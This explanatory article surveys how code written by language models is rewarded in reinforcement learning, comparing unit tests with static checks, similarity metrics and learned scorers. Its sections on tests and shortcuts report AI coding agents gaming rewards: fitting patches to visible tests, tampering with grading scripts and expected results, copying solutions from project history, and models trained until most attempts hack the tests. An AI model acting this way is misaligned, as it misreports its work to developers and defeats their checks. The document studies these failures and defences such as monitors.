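# Rewarding generated code without running it: static checks, similarity to reference solutions and learned scorers

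## How code is rewarded with and without running it

Developers train large language models to write programs partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task, software gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output. This is an execution-based reward. An execution-free reward is computed from the program's text alone. It can depend on whether the text parses, what an automatic checker reports about it, how closely it resembles a known solution, or what score a second trained model assigns to it.

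Developers want functional correctness, meaning that the program does what the task asks on every valid input. Both kinds of reward are proxy rewards, measurable scores that stand in for correctness. A test suite checks only a finite sample of inputs (and may have other flaws), and a text-based score doesn't test the program on any input.

### From a task to an update

Training repeats one loop many thousands of times. Each pass starts with a task, such as "write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers". The model being trained, called the policy, generates several answers, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or fragment of a word) partly at random. A reward function gives each rollout a number. An update rule then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in better rollouts more probable and those in worse rollouts less probable.

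The scoring step can be very short. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a unit-test reward function of about twenty lines. It saves the program and its tests to a temporary folder, runs the tests with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise. According to a comment in the listing, a production system needs a hardened sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on resources and network access.

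Much recent work uses an update rule from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, and counts a rollout as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same task. The trainer computes an advantage for every rollout,

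advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and applies it to each token in that rollout. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely, a negative one less likely. A separate penalty, the KL term, pulls the policy back towards a reference model so that it does not drift too far.

With a pass/fail reward, if five of ten rollouts pass, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each pass gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one passes, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the lone pass gets +3 and each failure gets −1/3. Giving a rare success this much weight helps if the program is right for good reasons. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a rollout that is right by chance gets the same large weight.

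### When a group teaches nothing

If all ten rollouts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all ten pass. The trainer has paid for ten rollouts and ten test runs, and the reward pushes the policy nowhere. (The KL term can still move the parameters, as *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes, but its pull is towards the reference model and has nothing to do with which programs work.)

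How often this happens depends on two numbers, the probability p that a single rollout passes and the number n of rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1−p)^n and all of them pass with probability p^n. The group is informative in the remaining cases, with probability

1 − (1−p)^n − p^n

For n = 10 this gives:

| Chance that one rollout passes | Chance that the group is informative |
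| --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.1% |
| 0.1 | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 65.1% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the policy nearly always solves wastes as many groups as one it almost never solves. The waste matters more on the harder task, because developers most want progress there and the policy has little left to learn from the easier one.

Uninformative groups are common in practice. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the same formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, counted groups while training two small models on mathematics and logic, and found that between 37% and 53% were informative. For code, Ouyang, Qian and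 colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, trained DiffuCoder, a model that fills in a masked program over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right. With ten rollouts per task, the unit-test reward stayed near zero throughout. A reward for merely producing some extractable code climbed to nearly 1 almost at once, which was just as uninformative because nearly every rollout earned it.

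One remedy is to keep the tests and sample more rollouts. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra tasks and discards every group whose rollouts all pass or all fail, so each update uses a full batch of informative groups. This mostly removes the hardest tasks from the batch. Sampling a hard task until it produces both a pass and a failure can take many rollouts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the average as 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, where p is the probability that a rollout passes, which gives 3 rollouts at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01.

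Another remedy is partial credit, where the reward is the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the all-or-nothing reward across three base models. Partial credit made the signal denser. In the main setting, 77.5% of the groups with any variation in reward had three or more distinct values. But the trained models did not perform better overall. In that setting, a single attempt succeeded 40.9% of the time with partial credit and 40.6% without, and at least one of sixteen attempts succeeded on 55.6% of tasks with partial credit and 57.6% without. The researchers' explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A brute-force shortcut can pass most tests, while a program that needs only one small fix can fail most of them. When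 no rollout in a group is fully correct, the updates from the partly correct ones point in different directions and tend to cancel.

This matters for execution-free rewards because many of them are continuous scores that almost never tie. Nearly every group then counts as "informative", whether or not the differences mean anything. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all ten programs are wrong, and a similarity score gives five of them 0.52 and the other five 0.50. The mean is 0.51, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if five programs had worked and five had not.

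### The kinds of execution-free reward

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, sorts rewards for code by whether the score comes from a deterministic tool, a comparison with a reference, or a learned evaluator. Unit tests and the simplest execution-free rewards both belong to the first group. Ouyang and colleagues give compact definitions of these execution-free rewards.

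A format reward is 1 if the training software can extract any code from the model's answer. A syntax reward is 1 if a parser can turn that code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), a tree of the program's expressions and statements. A static-analysis reward comes from a tool that inspects source code for defects without running it. Ouyang's group used Pylint, a Python checker that reports undefined names, unreachable code, unused variables and style problems, and rescaled its overall score to between 0 and 1. None of these rewards depends on the task, so a flawless sorting program gets full marks from all of them even if the task was to find a median.

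A similarity reward compares the program with a reference solution, a known correct program for the same task. The version in *Beyond Execution* gives 30% of the weight to overlap in short runs of tokens and 70% to overlap in the abstract syntax tree (AST), based on counts of the kinds of node and of which kinds appear beneath which. The reward checks the program only against the reference, so a correct program that solves the task differently gets a lower score.

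A learned scorer, or reward model, is a neural network that takes the task and the answer as input and outputs a number. It can in principle pick up anything visible in the text, including whether the program addresses the task. It needs labelled training data, and the labels often come from running tests. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scorer for patches, which are sets of edits to an existing codebase. The model compares a patch with a reference patch, generates a few questions about it, and uses sub-agents to search the codebase with read-only tools before giving a verdict. It never runs the patch, but its training labels, for patches to 3,700 software issues, came from tests run once beforehand.

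The differences appear when a program has an ordinary bug. Suppose a rollout for the median task sorts the list and returns the element at the halfway position. It returns the correct median for lists of odd length but is usually wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle values.

| Reward | What it needs besides the program | Score for the buggy median program |
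| --- | --- | --- |
| Format | nothing | 1 |
| Syntax | a parser | 1 |
| Static analysis | an analyser such as Pylint | high, as no name is undefined and no variable unused |
| Similarity | a reference solution | fairly high, as only one branch is missing |
| Learned scorer | a trained model, and labelled programs to train it | low only if the model has learned to spot the missing case |
| Unit tests (all must pass) | tests and a sandbox | 0 if some test has an even-length list with two different middle values |

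### Why developers look for alternatives to execution

Generated code cannot always be run to compute a reward. Zeng and colleagues give the example of private, corporate and legacy codebases that lack a reproducible environment or a thorough test suite. They add that even automated pipelines for building such environments succeed on only a limited share of repositories. In code completion, Masud and colleagues note, the target is often a fragment that cannot run by itself. For tasks with usable tests, they advise keeping execution as the main reward and adding other scores only in support.

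Where tests do exist, running them can take a lot of storage, memory and processor time. A coding agent that works on a whole repository needs a container, a packaged copy of the project with the right versions of everything it depends on. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that container images take up 295 GB for the SWE-smith task set and 605 GB for SWE-bench Verified. According to *SWE-World* (2026), repeatedly starting and managing containers also uses a great deal of memory and processor time and often destabilises training. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that light containers spent most of their time on setup and the agent's own actions, while more strongly isolated environments spent more on starting up and getting ready.

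The savings from not running code are limited, partly because better engineering can remove some of the overhead of running tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* describes a system that runs them without full container images. It cut storage to 13.5 GB and 89 GB and preparation time to about a quarter, and the trained models performed about as well. There is also less to save for short, self-contained programs. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced unit tests with Pylint, the time per rollout fell from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. Learned scorers need compute too, since every verdict takes at least one pass through a neural network, and the Dockerless scorer averages several full evaluations of each patch.

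The remaining problem is the sparse signal, which cheaper hardware doesn't fix by itself. A pass/fail test gives the same 0 to a nearly finished patch and to nonsense, and *SWE-RM* (2025) gives this as a reason to use a learned scorer in training. But the partial-credit experiments showed that finer-grained scores don't necessarily favour correct programs.

### Agreement on fixed outputs and agreement under training

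The quality of an execution-free reward depends on whether its score agrees with functional correctness on a fixed set of programs, and whether it still agrees after a model has been trained to raise it.

The first question is easy to test. Researchers collect programs, run the tests once to find out which are correct, and compare the results with the scorer's ratings. A common summary of the agreement is the AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a random correct program above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The second question takes a full training run to answer, and a good answer to the first does not settle it, as the following invented example shows.

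Suppose a static analyser gives 1 to any program with no undefined names and no unused variables, and 0 to every other program. An untrained policy writes 100 programs for the median task. Fifty score 1, and 40 of those are correct. The other 50 score 0, and 10 of those are correct. So 80% of correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones score 1, which gives an AUC of 0.80. Two of the ten incorrect programs that score 1 consist of a single line that returns the first element of the list. Removing them would only raise the AUC to 0.82.

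Training the policy on this score favours the one-liner on average. The one-liner earns a 1 every time, because one short line leaves the analyser nothing to flag, while the 98 genuine attempts are longer and earn a 1 about half the time. Suppose the policy ends up writing the one-liner 90 times in 100, and the other ten programs are clean, genuine attempts, eight of them correct. The average reward has risen from 0.50 to 1.00, while the share of correct programs has fallen from 50% to 8%. Every program now gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.50. Recovery is also hard, because groups with identical rewards give GRPO no learning signal.

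Only the mix of programs has changed, not the analyser. Training could instead have taught the policy to write tidier genuine attempts, and perhaps more correct ones. The starting AUC is 0.80 in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to predict which will happen.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. A score counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the example, the correlation starts at 0.6 and the true reward drops from 0.50 to 0.08. Under this definition, a proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that the base policy rarely shows, and training can make that behaviour common. They propose penalising the trained policy for moving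 away from the base policy, with a lighter penalty where the correlation is stronger.

Good agreement on fixed outputs also doesn't guarantee fast training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can learn very slowly from a scorer with a perfect ranking if the scorer gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. The theorem covers plain gradient ascent on the average score, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The variance depends on the policy as well as the scorer, so a reward model that works well for training one model may work poorly for another.

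Zeng and colleagues examined both questions using real scorers. They measured the scorers' AUC on recorded attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, then trained copies of one 9-billion-parameter model with different rewards. The last three columns give the percentage of issues each model resolved on that benchmark and two related ones.

| Reward in training | AUC on fixed attempts | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
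| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | – | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE Verifier, an earlier learned scorer | 0.667 | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Running the tests | – | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The earlier scorer ranks fixed attempts clearly better than chance, but training on it produced no gain on any of the three benchmarks. Training on Dockerless, which has a higher AUC, produced most of the gain that real tests did on two benchmarks and none on the third, where real tests added only 0.4 points. The differences are small, and two scorers are too few to show how high a scorer's AUC must be for training on it to help.

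## What unit tests miss and how they are gamed

In the AUC figures for Dockerless and the earlier scorer, a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. But tests can accept an incorrect program (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure). In training, a false pass rewards a bug and a false failure penalises a good solution.

### Wrong programs that pass

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks that researchers long used to compare models. One task asks for the common elements of two lists, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a ChatGPT answer that finds the common elements, sorts them, and then converts the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The program passes because the elements happen to come out in order on the original test inputs, but a list containing 6, 8 and 1 exposes the bug.

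The same group built EvalPlus, a framework that generates extra tests. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes about 30 difficult inputs per task. EvalPlus then makes many small changes to these inputs, such as adding one to a number or repeating a list item, and compares the tested program's output with the reference solution's. This raised the average number of tests per task from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had done no better than ChatGPT on the original tests overtook it. The choice of inputs mattered more than their number, since GPT-4 scored 78.0% on a reduced suite of about 16 tests per task, close to its result on the full one.

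Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the 164 reference solutions. One date checker rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets. Such an error also affects similarity rewards, which use the same reference.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how false passes affect training. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 short Python tasks. Half the runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other half used about 105 generated tests per task. The runs with the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. On unseen tasks, scored with generated tests, they finished only 0.20 percentage points behind, and both sets of runs improved on the starting model. This was not reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the true success rate went up.

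In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing rollout, the weak tests passed only wrong programs, so GRPO gave those programs all the positive advantage. But the proportion of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training with the weak tests left existing mistakes uncorrected but did not introduce new ones. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. The result may not hold for larger models, which can find more flaws in the tests to exploit.

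Generated tests also have errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as invalid inputs, time limits or faulty tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a programming problem where the added tests caught a wrong program but used inputs so slow to process that most correct solutions also failed.

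### Correct programs that fail

False failures are a bigger problem in benchmarks built from real software projects. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from issues that open-source developers have already fixed, and grades each patch with the tests those developers wrote for their own fix. The tests can depend on details that are missing from the issue. In one task, the model has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests run.

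This example comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which announced in February that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

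| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed.

The second reason was contamination. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce reference patches or exact task details from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter memorized from the project's release notes. The tests required this parameter, but the task description did not. Passing tests this narrow can reflect memorization more than coding skill.

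OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, the most common issue human reviewers named was weak tests, which let wrong solutions pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model tried to get wrong solutions past the tests of SWE-bench Pro V2 and succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks, according to a model judge.

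Datacurve estimated how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro make mistakes, using a random sample of 30 tasks and again a model as judge. VentureBeat reports that the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The figures for Datacurve's own competing benchmark were 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, but the gap is large.

Flawed tests also distort comparisons between easy and hard tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, found that poor-quality tasks were much more common among those its model never solved than among those it usually solved. Some tasks look hard only because the description is unclear or the tests reject good answers. If an execution-free score agrees poorly with the tests on tasks that seem hard, bad tests may be part of the cause.

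Some of these tasks can be repaired. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training set of software issues. To confirm a suspected false failure, an AI agent writes a patch that follows the description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail, then runs the tests on it. The usual repair adds the missing requirement to the description. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the final checks.

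### Shortcuts that agents find

A coding agent can also pass the tests without solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* separates leaks already in the environment, such as visible tests or a project history containing the fix, from shortcuts the agent seeks out, such as finding the published solution. Before training, the Qwen team removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. The team then reviewed attempts by its Qwen-Turbo model on the training tasks. Overall, 60.0% of attempts passed.

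| Behaviour | Source | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | environment | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project history | environment | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the grader | environment | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Interfering with the grading scripts | environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | environment | 3.7% | 47.3% |
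| Looking up an external fix | sought out | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | sought out | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team takes the low pass rates in the first five rows as a sign that its precautions had reduced the benefit of known leaks. That is plausible, but agents may also turn to these behaviours when they are stuck, which would make the pass rate low even if the behaviours helped. Leaks clearly can raise pass rates when nobody has cleaned the environment. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the commit history.

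The Qwen team then added a monitor to training. It examines the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edits, and applies a penalty when it finds a known shortcut. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer looks through new attempts for shortcuts to add to the list. These are the average results on three versions of SWE-bench (the first row is the sum of the other two):

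| Share of attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed, with nothing flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |

A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, because its pass rate was 7.7 points higher. But more than two-fifths of its passes involved a flagged shortcut. The improvement in the last row is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the same kind of monitor was used to penalize shortcuts in training and to measure them at the end. Any shortcut it missed counts as a legitimate solution.

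### Separating the test reward from the true reward

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids that uncertainty with a task whose true reward is exact and easy to compute. The model gets several numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one with its solution and one with the tests. The test reward is 1 if the tests pass. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle, and the researchers never use it in training. An attempt counts as a hack if it earns the test reward but not the true reward.

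Of eight models trained directly on the test reward, two learned to hack and the rest got better at the puzzle. The researchers then added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning the models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the tests, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to over 96% of attempts in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the similarly sized Llama 3.1 stayed near zero. Genuine performance declined as hacking spread.

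The habit carried over to other coding tasks. On HumanEval tasks with some tests visible, an AI monitor flagged 4% of one model's passing solutions as hacks before any of this training and 41% afterwards. Models had mostly overridden the check on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they wrote code to fit the visible tests.

Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true success rate reached about 78%. This filtering required checking every example against the true reward, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for software. Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalising hacking during training, which reduced it and let genuine performance recover. In this setting, applying the penalty required only a check for unauthorised file changes.

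Developers can block this route by keeping the tests out of the model's reach. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tests each patch in a separate environment and removes traces of the reference solution from the project. A second model then inspects each passing patch without running it, and any patch it classes as a hack gets no credit for correctness.

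That judgement can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 records of coding work, about half of which contained hacks. The best model available in January 2026 scored 45% at detection when it saw one record at a time and 63% when it could compare several, though newer models may do better.

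### Comparing other scores with imperfect tests

A scorer that judged every patch correctly would still look flawed when measured against imperfect tests. If tests reject 24% of correct patches and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, as in Datacurve's estimate, then out of 100 patches, half of them correct, they would fail 12 correct patches and pass about 4 wrong ones. The perfect scorer would disagree with the tests on these 16 or so patches, so its measured AUC would be only 0.85. A scorer trained on test results could get a higher AUC by learning which incidental details the tests require.

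Execution-free rewards may therefore help more when tests reject correct code than when they accept buggy code. If a correct patch fails because it uses the wrong function name, a similarity reward may still give it substantial credit. A learned scorer may also score it highly, which could help explain how training with a reward model such as CodeScaler can beat training on synthetic tests. The original HumanEval tests miss the sorting bug, and the code containing it, like the buggy median program, would probably also score well on the simpler execution-free rewards.

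The two kinds of reward can also be gamed in different ways. A policy gains nothing by tampering with the tests if the reward never uses them, but it can then raise its score by changing how the code looks. When the Qwen team trained models to build web pages using judges that relied on source code and screenshots, the models wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. With a judge that operated each page in a browser, code length stayed stable and scores on unseen tasks were higher. Copying the reference solution games both kinds of reward, since the copy passes the tests and gets full marks for similarity.

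## Text and structure similarity compared with test results

A similarity score is useful as a reward only if correct programs tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Researchers have long used similarity to compare code models, so there is plenty of evidence on this from studies that compared the scores of fixed sets of programs with test results or programmers' ratings.

### How BLEU, CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore work

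Machine-translation researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare a computer's translation with a human one. It counts runs of consecutive tokens, called n-grams. For each length n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. The score combines the four shares:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for short answers. It is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the lengths of the candidate and the reference.

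BLEU gives every token the same weight. Suppose a 50-token program matches the reference except for one wrong token in the middle. The error affects one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four, so the matching shares are 49/50, 47/49, 45/48 and 43/47, and BLEU is 0.95. The score is the same whether the wrong token is a comparison operator that breaks the program or a word in an error message. A correct program with a renamed variable usually scores lower, because the name occurs several times.

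Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, tried to fix this by adding three measures designed for code. CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

| Part | What it measures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | overlap in runs of one to four tokens | a single fatal token |
| Weighted n-gram match | overlap in single tokens, with keywords such as `int` and `return` counting five times as much | the order of the tokens |
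| AST match | share of the reference's subtrees that the candidate also contains, ignoring names | use of the wrong variable |
| Data-flow match | share of the reference's links between variables (where each value comes from) that the candidate also contains | a wrong operator or constant |

In one of their examples, a function returns `x` when it should return `y`, the average. BLEU is 95 out of 100 and the AST match is 100, but the data-flow match detects that the result comes from the wrong variable. In another, only the name of a local variable differs from the reference. BLEU is 76, the AST and data-flow matches are both 100, and CodeBLEU with equal weights is 88. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in the order of the table, which would raise CodeBLEU to 95.

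Those weights put 80% of the score on the AST and data-flow matches, which also miss some differences between the candidate and the reference. Changing `!=` to `==`, or 1 to 2, should leave both matches unchanged, because the AST match ignores the leaves of the tree and the data-flow match records only where values come from. Both also divide by the number of items in the reference, so only the n-gram parts penalise surplus code in the candidate.

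*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) replaces exact matching with similarities computed by a language model pretrained on code. The model takes each program together with the task description and turns every token into a vector that depends on its context. For each token in the candidate, the metric finds the most similar token in the reference, and the average of these similarities is the precision P. Recall R is the same average taken over the reference's tokens. For comparisons with test results, the paper combines the two as 10PR/(9P + R), which gives recall more weight.

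This approach can match `math.sqrt(x)` with `x ** 0.5`, which share almost no text. It also matches `os.rmdir` with `shutil.rmtree`, which the paper presents as two ways to delete a folder. But `os.rmdir` works only if the folder is empty, so a program using it may fail where the reference succeeds. The metric also leaves out symbols other than arithmetic operators. If the omitted symbols include comparison operators, a wrong `==` can affect the score only by changing the vectors of the tokens around it.

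Some training systems use simpler similarity measures, such as Python's SequenceMatcher, but most of the evidence on fixed outputs is about BLEU and its successors.

### Agreement with unit tests

Zhou and colleagues compared the metrics with test results on HumanEval, in the original Python and in translations into three other languages. The answers came from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Their main measure, Kendall's tau, compares only answers to the same task:

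tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (concordant pairs + discordant pairs)

A pair with one correct and one incorrect answer is concordant if the correct answer has the higher score. So (1 + tau)/2 is the within-task AUC, the probability that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one for the same task. The table gives tau, with the AUC in brackets. METEOR is an older translation metric that matches single tokens and penalises scattered matches.

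| Metric | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.48 (0.74) | 0.11 (0.56) | 0.39 (0.70) | 0.25 (0.62) |
| CodeBLEU | 0.50 (0.75) | 0.18 (0.59) | 0.37 (0.68) | 0.26 (0.63) |
| METEOR | 0.56 (0.78) | 0.30 (0.65) | 0.42 (0.71) | 0.32 (0.66) |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.55 (0.78) | 0.33 (0.66) | 0.42 (0.71) | 0.32 (0.66) |

All the metrics do better than chance. CodeBLEU's extra parts add little to BLEU, and CodeBLEU does slightly worse than BLEU in Python. CodeBERTScore beats BLEU in all four languages and has the highest average tau across them, but its lead over METEOR, which has no neural network, is tiny (0.405 against 0.400). The Python differences are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.09 for these metrics). The gap between Java and C++ is much larger, although the tasks are the same, and the paper does not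 explain it.

A learned scorer with an AUC of 0.667 on software issues brought no gain when Zeng and colleagues trained a model on it. BLEU and CodeBLEU reach that level only in Java and Python, although the settings are too different for a direct comparison.

Training a metric on test results can improve it. *MATCH* (2025) describes a learned scorer, trained on HumanEval's own pass/fail labels, that correlated with correctness better than earlier metrics on nearly every measure.

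### Agreement across systems and across tasks

Correlations are much higher when researchers compare whole systems. Ren and colleagues had ten programmers rate systems' outputs from 1 to 5 on three kinds of coding task. Systems' average CodeBLEU correlated with their average rating at 0.97 to 0.98. But each correlation rests on three or four systems. With so few points, any metric that ranks the systems correctly is likely to correlate strongly, and plain BLEU also reached 0.92 to 0.97.

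Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, tested six models on 1,651 programming problems. In Python, the correlation across models between average CodeBLEU and the share of tests passed is 0.90, calculated from their published averages. Stronger models write code that is correct more often and closer to the reference. This doesn't mean that, among ten answers from one model, the one closest to the reference is the most likely to be correct.

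Even for comparing systems, small differences in similarity scores don't reliably show which is better. In *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022), 16 programmers rated the helpfulness of five models' answers to 472 short Python tasks, mostly one-liners. To get more comparisons, the researchers created artificial models by replacing between 1% and 30% of a real model's answers with better or worse ones. They concluded that a gap of less than five points out of 100, on any of six metrics, is too small to identify the better model with 95% confidence. BLEU required a larger gap, since its scores disagreed with the programmers' ratings on 12% of the pairs with gaps of 5 to 10 points. Codex and a weaker model also had almost the same BLEU score, 33.0 and 33.1, although the programmers' average ratings, rescaled to 100, were 60 and 40.

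On a second dataset, Python classes that describe cards from the game Hearthstone, the threshold was two points. BLEU was again an exception and disagreed with the programmers on 27% of the pairs with gaps of four points or more. Both thresholds apply to averages over a whole test set. The researchers did not analyse individual answers, because reliable ratings would have required about 15 programmers per answer and they had four or five.

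Pooling answers to different tasks can also inflate the measured agreement between scores and test results. Suppose ten answers to an easy task all score 0.6, and eight are correct. Ten answers to a hard task all score 0.3, and one is correct. Within each task, the score cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the AUC is 0.50. Over all twenty answers the AUC is 0.85, because most of the correct ones belong to the easy task. GRPO compares rollouts only within a task, so this score would provide no training signal.

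Something similar may have happened in the C++ results on HumanEval. BLEU's tau within tasks was 0.11, but its Spearman correlation, which appears to be computed over the answers to all tasks together, was 0.30. The two coefficients have different scales, so comparing them gives only weak evidence.

### Near-copies that fail and rewrites that work

A similarity score can be high for a near-copy of the reference with one change that breaks it, and low for a correct program written another way. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) gives an example of each. The reference is a loop that checks whether a string is a palindrome by comparing characters from both ends. Changing `!=` to `==` makes it reject every palindrome except the empty string, yet the changed program scores 0.99 for similarity of text and structure. A one-line version that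 compares the string with its reverse is correct but scores 0.48.

They then measured the average scores for three kinds of program pair. The working rewrites are slow and fast solutions to the same problem, and the unrelated programs solve different problems. The researchers made the broken near-copies by using an automatic tool to make small changes to working programs, then keeping only the changed programs whose output was wrong on all of about 1,000 generated inputs. CrystalBLEU is a version of BLEU that ignores very common n-grams, and CodeScore is a model trained on execution results.

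| Metric | Working rewrite | Unrelated program | Broken near-copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

All four metrics can separate a solution to the right problem from a solution to the wrong one, but they also score the broken near-copies above the working rewrites. CodeBERTScore's gap looks small only because its scores occupy a narrow range, and GRPO would widen it by dividing by the standard deviation. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) summarises another study in which metrics based on neural-network vectors were also unreliable on small changes that alter behaviour.

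Retraining can make a learned metric more accurate on deceptive pairs. Dristi and Dwyer retrained CodeScore entirely on such pairs, and its average error on unseen deceptive pairs fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Its error on ordinary pairs rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

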